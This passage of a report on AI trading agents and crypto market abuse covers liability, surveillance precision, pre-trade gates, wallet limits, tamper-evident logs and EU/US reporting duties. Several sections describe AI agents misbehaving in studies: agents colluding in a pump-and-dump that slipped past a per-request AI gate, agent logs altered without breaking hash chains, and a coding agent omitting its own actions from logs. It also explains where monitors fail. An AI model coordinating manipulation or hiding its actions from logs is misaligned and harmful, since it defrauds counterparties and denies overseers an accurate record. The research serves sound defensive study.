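The deployer of an agent may be able to spend its money even if the agent signs its own transactions. The agent's key is often in a file on the deployer's computer or rented server, where the deployer can copy it. Secure hardware can prevent this copying. In October 2024, developers working with the AI company Nous Research and with Flashbots put a chatbot in secure hardware, where it held the password to its X account and the key to its Ethereum wallet.

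Even then, the deployer may be able to switch the agent off, change its instructions or update its code. Any of these powers would be a good reason to hold the deployer responsible. The difficult case is an agent that no one can update and that pays for its own servers. Its deployer still chose to launch it but, unlike the deployer in the earlier example, may be unable to act on a warning in the fifth week.

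Punishing the agent would achieve little, since it cannot go to prison and a court may be unable to reach its assets. The issuer of USDC can freeze USDC at a particular address, but nobody can do the same with ether. Sanctions may not apply to such an agent either. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the government could not sanction Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter or control, because the programs were not property. A court could distinguish those programs from an agent that holds assets and has an identifiable founder.

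### The Ooki DAO judgment

Sometimes a group controls a program and no single member is in charge. One example is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which makes decisions by voting, usually with tokens, and carries them out through programs on a blockchain. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a platform for leveraged crypto trading through a company, then transferred control to a DAO in 2021. According to the CFTC, they told users that this would make the platform safe from enforcement.

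The CFTC sued the group, by then named Ooki DAO, in September 2022, alleging illegal off-exchange trading, failure to register and failure to check customers' identities. It delivered the court papers through the website's help chatbot and a post in the DAO's online forum. A federal judge in San Francisco accepted this method of delivery and ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website.

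The judgment shows that a group cannot avoid a lawsuit just by having no registered company or named manager. It is a weaker precedent for market abuse, because the DAO did not contest the allegations and the charges did not require proof of intent. A spoofing charge requires proof of intent, and token holders who voted to fund an agent may never have discussed its strategy.

It is also unclear which members would have to pay. The CFTC counted token holders as members if they had voted, and one of its commissioners objected that this would punish people for taking part. In a 2024 case against another group, Lido DAO, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that several large investors were its partners and could be personally liable. Most people who buy an AI agent's token are only betting on its price. But Yu and colleagues note that the Eliza project adopted DAO-like control of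 its treasury, so holders who vote on how it uses the money are closer to Ooki's members.

### The privacy objection

Linking an address to a person exposes much more than identifying a trader in a share market, because everyone can read the address's entire history. Smirnov and colleagues warn that the link makes the owner a target for phishing, extortion and possibly physical attacks. It can also reveal the owner's trading strategy to competitors. A public register of agents and their owners would therefore harm many people who had done nothing wrong.

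The issuer of a credential can keep the name private and disclose it only in response to a lawful request, much as US brokers now do for the Consolidated Audit Trail. But issuers can leak data, and the Celsius records became public through a court case. Opponents of the audit trail have sued to stop it, even though only regulators are meant to use it.

A zero-knowledge proof offers more privacy because it lets an agent show that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The agent can also use a different pseudonym on each exchange, but regulators could then no longer see that the same trader had placed a false order on one exchange and a genuine order on another. An issuer could keep a way to link the pseudonyms under a court order, but users would then have to trust the issuer again.

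Regulators could also limit identification to large traders. The SEC already gives an identification number to anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of shares in a day. On a public chain, a similar threshold would exempt most ordinary users, but a manipulator could stay below it by splitting trades across many addresses.

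## What a monitor can detect, and checks on the agent itself

A monitor can detect suspicious trading without knowing who runs the agent, but it needs data on the right events. These are spread across the public chain, the flow of orders before a builder assembles the block, and the records kept by the agent's own software. Some controls check an order before the agent sends it.

### Three places to observe an agent

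The public chain records every executed trade, with the trader's address, the size and the position in the block. A monitor can use these records to find many sandwich attacks and wash trades, and to connect a purchase that inflated an oracle's price with the loan that followed. The chain does not record pending orders that the sender withdrew, matching trades on a conventional exchange, or what the trader knew.

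Records of order flow can help show what a trader knew. Mempool archives indicate whether an order was public, and auction records indicate which searchers could read it. These records can also help identify attacks on private orders, which are harder to recognise in block data. In a typical attack on a public Ethereum order, the attacker's trades are right next to the victim's. In attacks on private orders, Heimbach and colleagues found a median distance of 58 transactions from the attacker's first trade to the victim's, and 131 from the victim's to the attacker's last.

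No outsider sees the whole order flow, because most trades now go through private channels. Auction records are also incomplete, so the orders that Heimbach and colleagues could not match to an auction may have passed through one outside their data. The records can therefore prove that searchers had access to an order, but not that they lacked it.

The agent's own records may contain its instructions, its messages to other agents, the data it read and the trades it considered but never sent. They are the best evidence of purpose, but the deployer usually controls them.

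| | Public chain | Order flow | Agent's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | The trades and the victim's loss | Who could have seen the victim's order | Whether the agent reacted to that order |
| Spoofing | Cancelled orders, if the exchange publishes its order book on-chain | Pending swaps that the sender replaced | Why the agent placed and cancelled orders |
| Wash trading | Round trips and links between wallets | Little more | The agent's goal and the wallets it used |
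| Oracle manipulation | The purchases, the price change and the loan | Whether one sender submitted them together | Any plan that connects them |
| Usually hidden | The owner, the intent and trades elsewhere | Orders sent through other channels, and intent | Anything the software did not record |

### Why return statistics miss the direction of feedback

Regulators also monitor whole markets, using measures such as volatility, turnover and the frequency of large losses. In a paper from November 2026, Aldridge proves that these measures cannot show whether traders in a pool amplify price moves or dampen them. That difference largely determines how long a run of losses lasts.

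In the model, the pool's return in period t, measured as the change in the logarithm of its price, is:

r_t = β·D_{t−1} + η_t

D_{t−1} is +1 if the previous return was positive and −1 if it was negative. The term η_t is the effect of outside news, and s is its typical size. The feedback from traders is β = λ(h − α), where h is the amount traded by people or agents who follow the last price move, and α is the amount traded by those who trade against it. Both are fractions of the pool's reserve, and λ, about 2 in a constant-product pool, converts them into a price change. β is positive if trend-followers trade more than their opponents and negative if they trade less.

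A simple example shows the problem. Two markets each have eight returns:

| | Returns in order (%) | Longest run of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-followers dominate | +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| Their opponents dominate | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 |

The two markets differ only in the order of their gains and losses. Each has four gains and four losses of the same size, so they have the same volatility and the same frequency of losses.

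The general proof uses the same idea. The previous return is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the new return is the news plus β half the time and the news minus β the other half. Changing β to −β swaps the two halves and leaves the overall distribution unchanged, with variance β² + s², where s is the standard deviation of the news. Turnover is also the same if equal amounts of money follow the trend in one market and oppose it in the other. Any rule based only on turnover and the distribution of single-period returns therefore gives the same result for both markets.

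The length of a run of losses does depend on the sign of β. Aldridge calls a period stressed if the return is below −c, where c is a chosen threshold. The expected number of stressed periods in a row is:

E[L] = 1 ÷ G((c − β)/s)

G(x) is the probability that the news, measured in units of s, is below x. With normally distributed news, c equal to zero, and feedback as strong as the news, a run lasts 6.3 periods on average when trend-followers dominate and 1.19 periods when their opponents do.

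A monitor can recover the sign of β by looking at returns in sequence. The simplest test is to count how often a return has the same sign as the one before. If this happens more than half the time, it indicates that trend-followers dominate. The monitor can also compute the variance ratio, Var(r_t + r_{t−1}) ÷ 2Var(r_t), which is above 1 when β is positive and below 1 when it is negative.

The sign count has an error rate of at most δ if the number of observations is at least 9(s/β)²·ln(1/δ). No test can achieve that error rate for both signs of β with fewer than ½(s/β)²·ln(1/(4δ)) observations. If the feedback is a tenth as strong as the news and the acceptable error rate is 5%, about 2,700 observations (16 weeks of hourly prices) are enough for the sign count, and any test would need at least 80.

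These results assume that news is symmetric, independent from one period to the next, and constant in scale. The sample sizes also require normally distributed news and feedback no stronger than the news. Real crypto prices break the assumption of constant scale because markets alternate between calm and volatile periods. In the hourly data for three crypto-assets that Aldridge and colleagues used, this made losses of more than 2% cluster in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if the losses had been independent. Trend-following can also produce such runs, but the variance ratios were only 1.010 to 1.017, not significantly different from 1. A monitor therefore has to adjust for changes in volatility before interpreting a run of losses.

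Monitoring each agent's results separately can also mislead. In the model, a trend-following agent that changes its position in steps of one half is stressed for at most two periods in a row because it sells as the price falls, but those sales prolong the stress for everyone else.

The result is about market stability, and following a trend is lawful. A regulator could therefore use serial statistics to decide which pools deserve attention, but not to determine whether anyone there broke a rule. Aldridge also finds that profit-seeking agents in such a pool may learn to buy ahead of the trend-followers' predictable purchases. This resembles front-running, but the agents need only past prices.

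### Rare abuse and false alerts

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alerts when abuse is rare. Suppose 0.1% of 10 million trades are abusive, and a test catches 99% of abusive trades and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag 9,900 abusive trades and 99,900 honest ones, so about 91% of its alerts would be false.

| | Trades | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
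| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,800 |

Only 9% of the alerts are correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 18,300 hours. The share of alerts that are correct is called precision, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula:

precision = p·TPR ÷ (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of trades that are abusive, TPR is the share of abusive trades the test catches, and FPR is the share of honest trades it flags. Catching every abusive trade would add only 100 correct alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90,000 false alerts and raise precision to 50%.

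Conventional surveillance has the same problem. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts in money-laundering and trade surveillance are false. Half the alerts from one of the paper's models were correct, but the model was tested on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. It flagged 60% of the suspicious accounts and 15% of the harmless ones. If only 0.1% of accounts were suspicious, about one alert in 250 would be correct at the same rates.

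A monitor can improve precision by narrowing the group of trades it tests. If all 10,000 abusive trades in the example were among one million trades in thinly traded tokens, testing only that million would produce 9,900 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) recommends this approach for insider trading on Polymarket, where only some markets concern events that insiders could know about in advance. But the monitor misses any abuse outside the chosen group.

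A second test also helps if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Applying another test with the same accuracy to the 109,800 alerts would leave 9,801 correct and 999 false. In practice the errors often overlap, because a market maker that cancels many orders can trigger several tests. Looking for repeated behaviour by one trader, as in studies of sandwich attacks, removes many coincidences but misses traders who offend only occasionally.

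False alerts can also distort research. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that when researchers build a dataset from a detector's output, the false cases satisfy the same rule as the real ones, so they are not random noise. A model trained on such data may learn to reproduce the detector's mistakes.

### Gates and alerts in TradeGauntlet

*TradeGauntlet*, the simulator built by Nandi and colleagues, separates gates from detectors. A gate checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it, while a detector looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. The main experiment ran 1,680 simulated sessions on an order-book exchange, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every 60 seconds, the model received the order book and the results of its earlier orders, and decided what to do next.

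Each model had one of two lawful tasks, either to buy 40 units cheaply or to act as a market maker by offering to buy and sell. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The basic gate rejected very large orders, orders at a third price level on the same side, and orders that would trade against the model's own. A stricter version, the aggregate gate, also capped the total size of the model's waiting orders on each side.

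The buying task produced no conduct alerts. In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which the model's new order would have traded with one of its own waiting orders. The fills in the table are the average number of units the model both bought and sold.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with alerts, no gate | Sessions with alerts, aggregate gate | Fills, no gate | Fills, aggregate gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
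| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The aggregate gate eliminated the alerts but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of that reduction came from a rule unrelated to self-matching. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 were for orders at too many price levels and 16 were for self-matches. The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of fills, but it reduced Haiku's fills without a detectable benefit.

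Nandi and colleagues warn that an absence of alerts does not show that an agent is compliant. If a gate rejects every self-match, a self-match alert is impossible, whatever the agent tries to do. Likewise, if a gate caps an agent's waiting orders at twice the normal market depth, a detector that looks for three times that depth cannot raise an alert. A log of rejected orders is more informative because it includes what the agent attempted.

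Detectors can mistake legitimate trading for manipulation. One trained on examples of manipulation flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker, and the number rose to 23 when an alert from any of three detectors was enough to flag a session. Traders can also adapt to fixed rules once they know them, so a detector's success on past cases may overstate how well it will work later. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to devise strategies that avoid detection, it refused in all 240 rounds, but other models and people may not refuse.

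The simulation had one asset and one monitored account, both models came from the same company, and 118 sessions were incomplete. The simulation also used an order book, so its rules about waiting orders would not apply to an AMM. The self-matching result could still be relevant to a DEX, because an agent that accidentally trades with itself leaves a record that resembles wash trading.

### Limits in the wallet

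Some limits have to be enforced outside the language model, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* None of the seven designs with released code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to help national regulators assess pre-trade controls and testing at firms that use algorithmic trading.

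On a public chain, the wallet itself can enforce limits. *AESP* (2026) describes a system that checks each payment against a maximum amount, a list of approved addresses, and daily, weekly and monthly budgets. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping such fixed limits close to the wallet and having software or people outside the chain judge whether a trade is appropriate.

A check made before signing can become outdated, because prices may change before the trade executes. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses this with conditions that the wallet's program enforces during execution. Suppose an agent wants to buy ETH with 20,000 USDC in the example pool. A simulation predicts it will receive 9.90 ETH, so the program cancels the transaction unless the wallet's ETH balance rises by at least 9.80. Other conditions can protect payments to third parties and limit who may withdraw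 tokens from the wallet.

In Ghosh's tests, this system prevented 131 of 140 harmful scenarios (93.6%) and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A simple list of approved actions prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios, and a simulation without the extra conditions prevented 57.9%. The system's nine failures were all slow drains, in which each swap lost too little to break the rules, but the session budget of $5,000 limited the loss. Ghosh designed the scenarios, so the percentages may not carry over to real attacks.

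These controls protect the agent's owner but do little to protect the people it trades with. A successful sandwich attack increases the wallet's balance, so a test for losses alone would not detect it. A spending limit reduces the harm but does not prevent it. With a limit of 10,000 USDC per trade, an agent attacking the 20,000 USDC purchase in the example pool would earn about 199 USDC before fees instead of 396.

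Blocking certain actions is more direct. An agent that cannot place waiting orders cannot spoof an order book, and in Byrd's experiment the learner without that ability never received a positive spoofing score. An agent that cannot submit bundles will find it much harder to surround a victim's trade reliably. But blocking waiting orders also rules out ordinary market making, and blocking bundles removes a useful safeguard for arbitrage. Neither restriction prevents wash trading, which needs only permission to buy and sell.

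A monitor that checks requests one at a time can also miss a scheme that unfolds over several steps or involves several agents. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, simulated an exchange with ten language-model agents and gave some of them manipulative roles. A gate based on another language model reviewed each financial request but not the agents' messages to each other. The gate labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious and blocked 503 of them. It blocked 45.8% of those it labelled as pump-and-dumps, but none of the 41 it labelled as spoofing or the 14 it labelled as front-running. The same gate supplied the labels, so these figures do not measure its accuracy.

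In one run, an agent created a token called MOON, privately arranged for a second agent to promote it, and attracted a third agent as a buyer. Late in the run, the gate blocked four attempts by the creator to sell. It flagged the next attempt but let it through, and the creator's balance fell to zero in the same round. The scheme became clear only when Li and colleagues connected the messages, requests and balances. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when a rule depends on an agent's earlier steps, software must have access to those steps and check the rule while the agent is running.

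### Tamper-evident logs

A gate or an investigator that relies on earlier steps needs an accurate record of them. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the hash of each log entry from its contents, its number and the hash of the previous entry:

H_i = SHA-256(H_{i−1}, i, entry_i)

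If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 51. A deployer with full control of the log could recompute every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash must be kept where the deployer cannot alter it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes recording it on a blockchain. For checking large logs, *Right to History* (2026) cites a related method that needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

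A hash chain can reveal that someone changed an entry later, but not that an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with AI coding agents. They made the software that ran one agent omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. In the 16 agent frameworks they examined, the same software both ran the agent and wrote the only record.

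The best of the AI models that reviewed the logs noticed only about half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues detected 64 of 66 alterations by comparing the logs with a separate record kept outside the agent's software, and this method raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Even without tampering, one widely used coding agent left some of the model's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

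An independent record matters most when a deployer claims that an agent did nothing wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that one reliable record of a violation can disprove such a claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no relevant action is missing. To check a claim that an agent never traded with itself in March, for example, an investigator would need the list of the agent's wallets and a complete record of their trades from a source the deployer does not control.

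Trading agents are easier to check than coding agents here, because the public chain already provides an independent record of their trades. An investigator can compare that record with the agent's log to find trades missing from the log and logged trades that failed or never happened. The comparison does not cover wallets that the deployer has not disclosed, or orders that never reached the chain. For those orders, the investigator would need records from the wallet service or the private channel.

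Even a complete log may not show what an agent was trying to do. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examined what language-model agents wrote while trading in a simulated market. Agents instructed to punish competitors often mentioned punishment. In 382,700 notes and reasoning records from agents without such instructions, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, always about the market's response. According to the study, these texts reveal what an agent pays attention to, not what causes its actions. The reasoning of OpenAI's model was unavailable to the study because the company hides it, so some deployers may have no full reasoning record to give an investigator.

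## Who could be required to monitor or prevent abuse

Several parties handle a trade on its way to a public chain, and each holds some of the records that a monitor would need. EU law requires some firms to look for market abuse in crypto-assets and sets detailed rules for doing so, but this duty falls mainly on firms with customers. The builders and validators who decide the order of trades probably don't have to report anything, although regulators can punish them for abuse they commit themselves.

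### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | EU duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading website or wallet provider | The trade before the user signs it | Trades through its own software | Only if it provides a licensed service, such as transmitting orders |
| Operator of a private channel or auction | The pending order and who else received it | Access by searchers who misuse orders | Unsettled |
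| Builder | Every bundle and private order it receives | Any transaction in its own blocks | None, in ESMA's view |
| Relay | Whole blocks before publication | Blocks that pass through it | Unsettled |
| Validator | Usually only the header until it signs | Little, unless it builds its own blocks | None, in ESMA's view |
| Second-layer sequencer | Every order in its queue | Any order in its queue | Unsettled |
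| Centralised exchange | Customers' names and all orders on its platform | Orders, withdrawals and accounts | Yes |
| Agent platform | The instructions and trades of every agent it runs | Any trade by those agents | Probably, if it manages customers' portfolios or executes their orders |
| Deployer | The agent's instructions, logs and profits | All the agent's trades | Possibly, if it trades professionally |

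Builders are well placed to recognise a sandwich attack, because they receive the searcher's whole bundle. They can also see failed attempts, because they receive bundles that lose the bidding and never reach the chain. But a builder that refuses sandwich bundles gives up income, and a rival that accepts them can outbid it for the block.

Relays can also filter blocks, and some do so to comply with US sanctions. Filtering out sandwich attacks is harder than checking addresses against a sanctions list, because the relay has to recognise a pattern of trades, and many trades match that pattern by coincidence.

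Wallets and websites can protect their own users with little effort by sending trades through a private channel and setting a sensible slippage tolerance, although they cannot stop an attacker.

An agent platform's operator can see the most about what its agents are doing. When DX Research Group's vaults rushed to buy the same token, outsiders could see only the matching trades. The platform's records could show whether the agents had decided separately or followed a common instruction from their owners. A deployer who runs an agent independently has similar records for that agent, but also has the most to lose by reporting it.

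### The EU duty to report

MiCA does not regulate a DEX that has no operator. Cerha Hempel's *Testing the Boundaries of MiCA’s DeFi Exemption* quotes the recital that excludes services provided "in a fully decentralized manner without any intermediary". This exclusion does not protect sandwich attackers from MiCA's market-abuse rules, because they provide no service and the rules apply to any person.

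The duty to monitor is narrower, as Article 92 of MiCA applies only to people who professionally arrange or execute transactions in crypto-assets. They must have systems to prevent and detect market abuse, and they must report any reasonable suspicion of it to their national regulator. Unlike the equivalent duty in MAR, this duty also covers the workings of the blockchain itself, such as how validators agree on blocks.

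The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/885* (2025). They took effect on 9 September 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulation on RTS on market abuse under MiCA published in OJ* (2025). A firm must do the following:

1. Monitor every order it receives or transmits and every transaction it executes, whether or not the trade takes place on a blockchain.
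2. Produce alerts for activity that needs further analysis. Its systems must be able to replay order-book data and cope with algorithmic trading.
3. Have trained staff analyse suspicious activity.
4. Send a STOR without delay once it has a reasonable suspicion, and keep this secret from the suspect.
5. Keep its analysis for five years, including its reasons for not reporting.

Suppose a licensed trading app sends a client's 20,000 USDC purchase to the example pool, and a bot sandwiches it. The app took part in the trade, so its operator must consider whether to report the attack. The STOR template has a field for wallet addresses, and if the operator does not know the attacker's name, it can enter "NA" and explain why. Under the regulation, the operator should also consider public information, including the ledger, where it might find thousands of similar trades by the same bot.

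The app does not have to watch other people's trades in that pool. ESMA's final report on its draft of these rules, *Draft technical Standards specifying certain requirements* (2024), explains that firms need to monitor only activity within their own business. If the next victim trades directly from a personal wallet, there may be no firm with a duty to report the attack. This gap matters more than it would in a share market because MiCA has no general system of transaction reports in which a regulator could find the trade.

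The rules have no separate category for AI agents. Their definition of algorithmic trading covers programs that decide whether, when and at what price to trade "with limited or no human intervention". ESMA considered this definition wide enough to include strategies based on machine learning. A firm's systems must therefore be able to handle trading by AI agents, but the firm does not have to identify which customers use them.

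ESMA's *Guidelines on supervisory practices for competent authorities* (2025) asks national regulators to analyse trading data themselves, combine on-chain and off-chain records where possible, and watch social media for false information. They should also have a written procedure for handling suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs), with criteria for grading each case by severity and recurrence. Regulators must make every effort to comply and give ESMA their reasons if they do not.

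According to the guidelines, STORs may no longer work as a tool against abuse if a licensed firm sends many of its customers' orders to platforms outside the EU. Sending orders to a DEX creates a similar problem, because there is no operator to file a report about the other side of the trade.

### How ESMA's position on MEV changed

In March 2024, an ESMA consultation gave MEV as a "well-known" example of something that may suggest market abuse, describing a miner or validator that reorders transactions to front-run someone. Ledger Insights' *Does the EU’s MiCA law ban MEV crypto transactions?* reported that the proposal appeared to make MEV reportable. Peter Kerstens, a European Commission adviser who helped draft MiCA, said that not all MEV is abusive, but that trading on information from the mempool very probably is.

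ESMA received 28 answers on who should have to report. Eighteen opposed including miners and validators, and fourteen objected to the assumption that MEV is always abuse. These critics still accepted that some forms are abusive, such as sandwich attacks and the use of inside information from private mempools. Two respondents suggested that searchers and builders should report instead, because they arrange the trades.

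In its final report that December, ESMA confirmed that validators, searchers and builders can all be liable for insider dealing or manipulation, but concluded that they should not have to monitor others or report abuse. It gave three reasons: the responses had not shown whether these parties could see what others were doing, new technical designs were expected to reduce harmful MEV, and a reporting duty might drive validators out of the EU.

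Builders' limited view of trading is a weak argument against requiring them to monitor for abuse. ESMA does not expect an exchange to see trades made elsewhere, and a builder could likewise monitor only the bundles it receives. The expected technical improvement has also been uneven, and attacks continue on Solana.

ESMA then decided not to define the reporting parties in the regulation, because a fixed definition would be hard to change as regulators gained experience. The regulation that the Commission adopted in April 2025 does not mention MEV. ESMA had earlier used MEV in general as a warning sign, but in its guidelines for supervisors it asks them to look for "abusive MEV strategies" and names validators who front-run as possible insiders. In its July 2025 article on MEV, ESMA still said that regulated firms may have to report instances of MEV in STORs.

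Without a definition, it is unclear whether searchers are covered. In its 2024 consultation, ESMA proposed to include anyone who trades crypto-assets professionally with their own money, and treated a dedicated trading desk as a sign of this. Many searchers fit that description, yet ESMA later said that searchers should be exempt. It is also unclear whether a trading firm that deploys AI agents is covered. If it counts as a professional trader, it must monitor its own agents and report them when it suspects abuse.

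In February 2026, ESMA published a question about who must report, *Personal scope of persons professionally arranging or executing transactions under MiCA*. It forwarded the question to the Commission, and no answer had been published as of April.

The Commission could change the rules as part of its review of MiCA, which it opened for comment in May 2026. Linklaters' *MiCA review asks whether EU’s crypto regime is fit for the future* explains that the Commission is asking whether licensed firms should investigate the DEXs they use, warn clients about the risks, or accept liability when something goes wrong. The Commission also asks about certifying decentralised programs, but does not suggest regulating fully decentralised services directly. The consultation closed on 30 September, after an extension reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA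 review consultation* (2026). According to the law firm Cahill, the Commission's full report is due by 30 June 2027, with a legislative proposal if appropriate.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

No federal rule in the United States specifically requires builders, relays or validators to look for market abuse. Centralised crypto exchanges must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but that duty comes from anti-money-laundering law. Registered futures exchanges must monitor their markets for manipulation, so the duty to monitor depends on what people trade and where.

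During much of 2026, US agencies explained which wallet and website providers do not have to register. On 13 April, SEC staff issued a statement on software that helps users prepare and send trades in crypto-asset securities from their own wallets. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) says the statement covers websites and downloadable wallet software. Staff will not object if a provider that meets certain conditions operates without registering as a broker. Croke Fairchild's *Between “Front-End” and “Broker”* (2026) summarises the main conditions as no custody, no advice and no discretion, and adds that there are limits on fees.

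A platform that runs AI agents for customers would probably fail the test of discretion, because its agents choose the trades. McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Crypto User Interfaces* treats discretion, order routing and execution as broker activities. A wallet that only passes on trades from an agent the user runs elsewhere has a better chance of qualifying. The SEC's broker rules apply only if the agents trade securities, such as tokenised shares, so trading ether does not bring a platform under them.

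The statement is also a weak foundation for long-term policy. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it is non-binding and lasts five years. Another law firm, Chapman, reports that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce asked for a more permanent approach. Chapman also describes a letter of 17 March in which the CFTC let the wallet company Phantom connect users to regulated derivatives without registering as an introducing broker (a firm that passes on customers' orders). The exchange that receives Phantom users' orders still has to monitor trading.

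The CLARITY Act was meant to replace such piecemeal guidance with general rules, but in September the Senate declined to take it up, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

The UK's new rules for crypto-assets start in October 2027, according to Linklaters. Until then, the UK's version of MAR requires firms to monitor trading in financial instruments, including the crypto derivatives it covers. It does not cover ordinary purchases of ether.

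International standards allow for a wider duty. In 2023 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of national regulators, recommended looking for a "responsible person" behind each decentralised service. ESMA explains that this includes anyone with control or sufficient influence. Regulators should consider whether that person can identify and disclose MEV strategies and, where practicable, reduce their effects. Developers might qualify if they can still update a DEX's programs, but probably not if nobody can change them.

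### Objections to wider duties

Industry groups argue that validators are neutral infrastructure. In its response to ESMA, the trade association Blockchain4Europe compared a duty on validators to making a restaurant's kitchen judge each order by the customer's health needs. Other respondents compared validators to telecoms companies. Paradigm objected to applying market-abuse rules to crypto's "base layer" and warned that rules forcing blockchains into one design could harm consumers.

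The comparison with a telecoms company suits a validator that signs a block without seeing its contents. It suits a builder less well, because a builder's software examines each bundle and chooses the most profitable combination. A telecoms company does not normally earn more by ordering customers' messages according to their contents. A duty could therefore cover builders but not validators that let builders choose the transactions.

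ESMA has warned that if validators left the EU, it would be harder for regulators to supervise the EU firms that rely on them. One option is to put the duty on firms with EU customers. For example, a trading app could be required to use only private channels that ban sandwich attacks, wherever the operator is based. This would give the app's customers some protection, but it would not cover people who trade directly from their own wallets.

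Private pressure can also work across borders. However, when suspect validators on Solana lost their financial support, attackers adapted, which suggests that pressure on one group of intermediaries has limited effect.

A third concern is that monitoring would give more power to a few companies. Titan alone has recently built about half of Ethereum's blocks. If the law required Titan to exclude abusive trades, it could shut out honest traders by mistake or use the rule as an excuse to exclude competitors. A duty to report is safer because the trade still goes through and a regulator decides whether it was abusive. But the regulator would need to protect the reports, since they could reveal profitable strategies.

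EU rules let firms outsource monitoring to surveillance companies, but the firms remain responsible and must keep enough expertise to check the work. ESMA's stakeholder group warned that many firms might choose the same provider, which could create a systemic risk. ESMA agreed that this may need watching but suggested that competition authorities could do it.

Workload is a stronger objection to reporting every attack than to monitoring in general. Heimbach and colleagues counted an average of about 1,600 sandwich attacks a day on public orders on Ethereum. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 270 hours a day, for attacks that typically earn $10. However, the EU rules allow a firm to put several related trades in one STOR. These attacks came from only 195 bots, so a builder could investigate each bot and report it once, with updates as needed.

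ESMA expects smaller firms to need simpler systems, but it refused to let them review those systems every 18 months instead of every 12. It also rejected fully automatic suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs). Having staff check alerts costs money, but without those checks regulators would have to sort the alerts themselves, and they know less about the firm's customers.

### Designs that remove the opportunity

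A market can also prevent some abuse without monitoring. The most widely used measure that ESMA lists is the separation of builders from proposers, which covered 85 to 95% of Ethereum's blocks. It was mainly meant to let small validators share in MEV income and to reduce the temptation to rewrite old blocks. It does not protect traders. ESMA cites 2024 research by Capponi and colleagues that found this separation encourages builders to seek more MEV, so it may increase the harm.

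In a **batch auction**, the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and executes them at one price. If two buyers each spend 20,000 USDC in the example pool, they receive 9.80 ETH each, instead of 9.90 for the first and 9.71 for the second. An attacker who bought and sold in the same batch would pay and receive the same price and gain nothing. But someone who can predict a large order could still buy in one batch and sell in a later one, and whoever runs the auction may be able to leave orders out.

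**Encrypted mempools** hide users' orders until validators have fixed their sequence, then reveal and execute them. This prevents searchers from reading an order and trading ahead of it, and makes a false pending swap useless as a signal. ESMA warns that visible details such as the fee or the sender's address may still give an order away. The protection also depends on the encryption or secure hardware that hides the orders. If users can refuse to reveal an order after others have revealed theirs, they can back out of losing trades, much as some Polymarket traders did by blocking settlement.

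Under **time-based ordering**, the chain executes trades in the order they arrived. Because nodes disagree about that order, some designs follow the order in which a large enough share of nodes received the trades. This rule does not always produce a consistent order. Suppose three nodes receive three trades in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three nodes received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A, so every possible order contradicts a majority. A 2020 design by Kelkar and colleagues avoids this problem by applying the rule to the order of whole blocks instead of individual trades.

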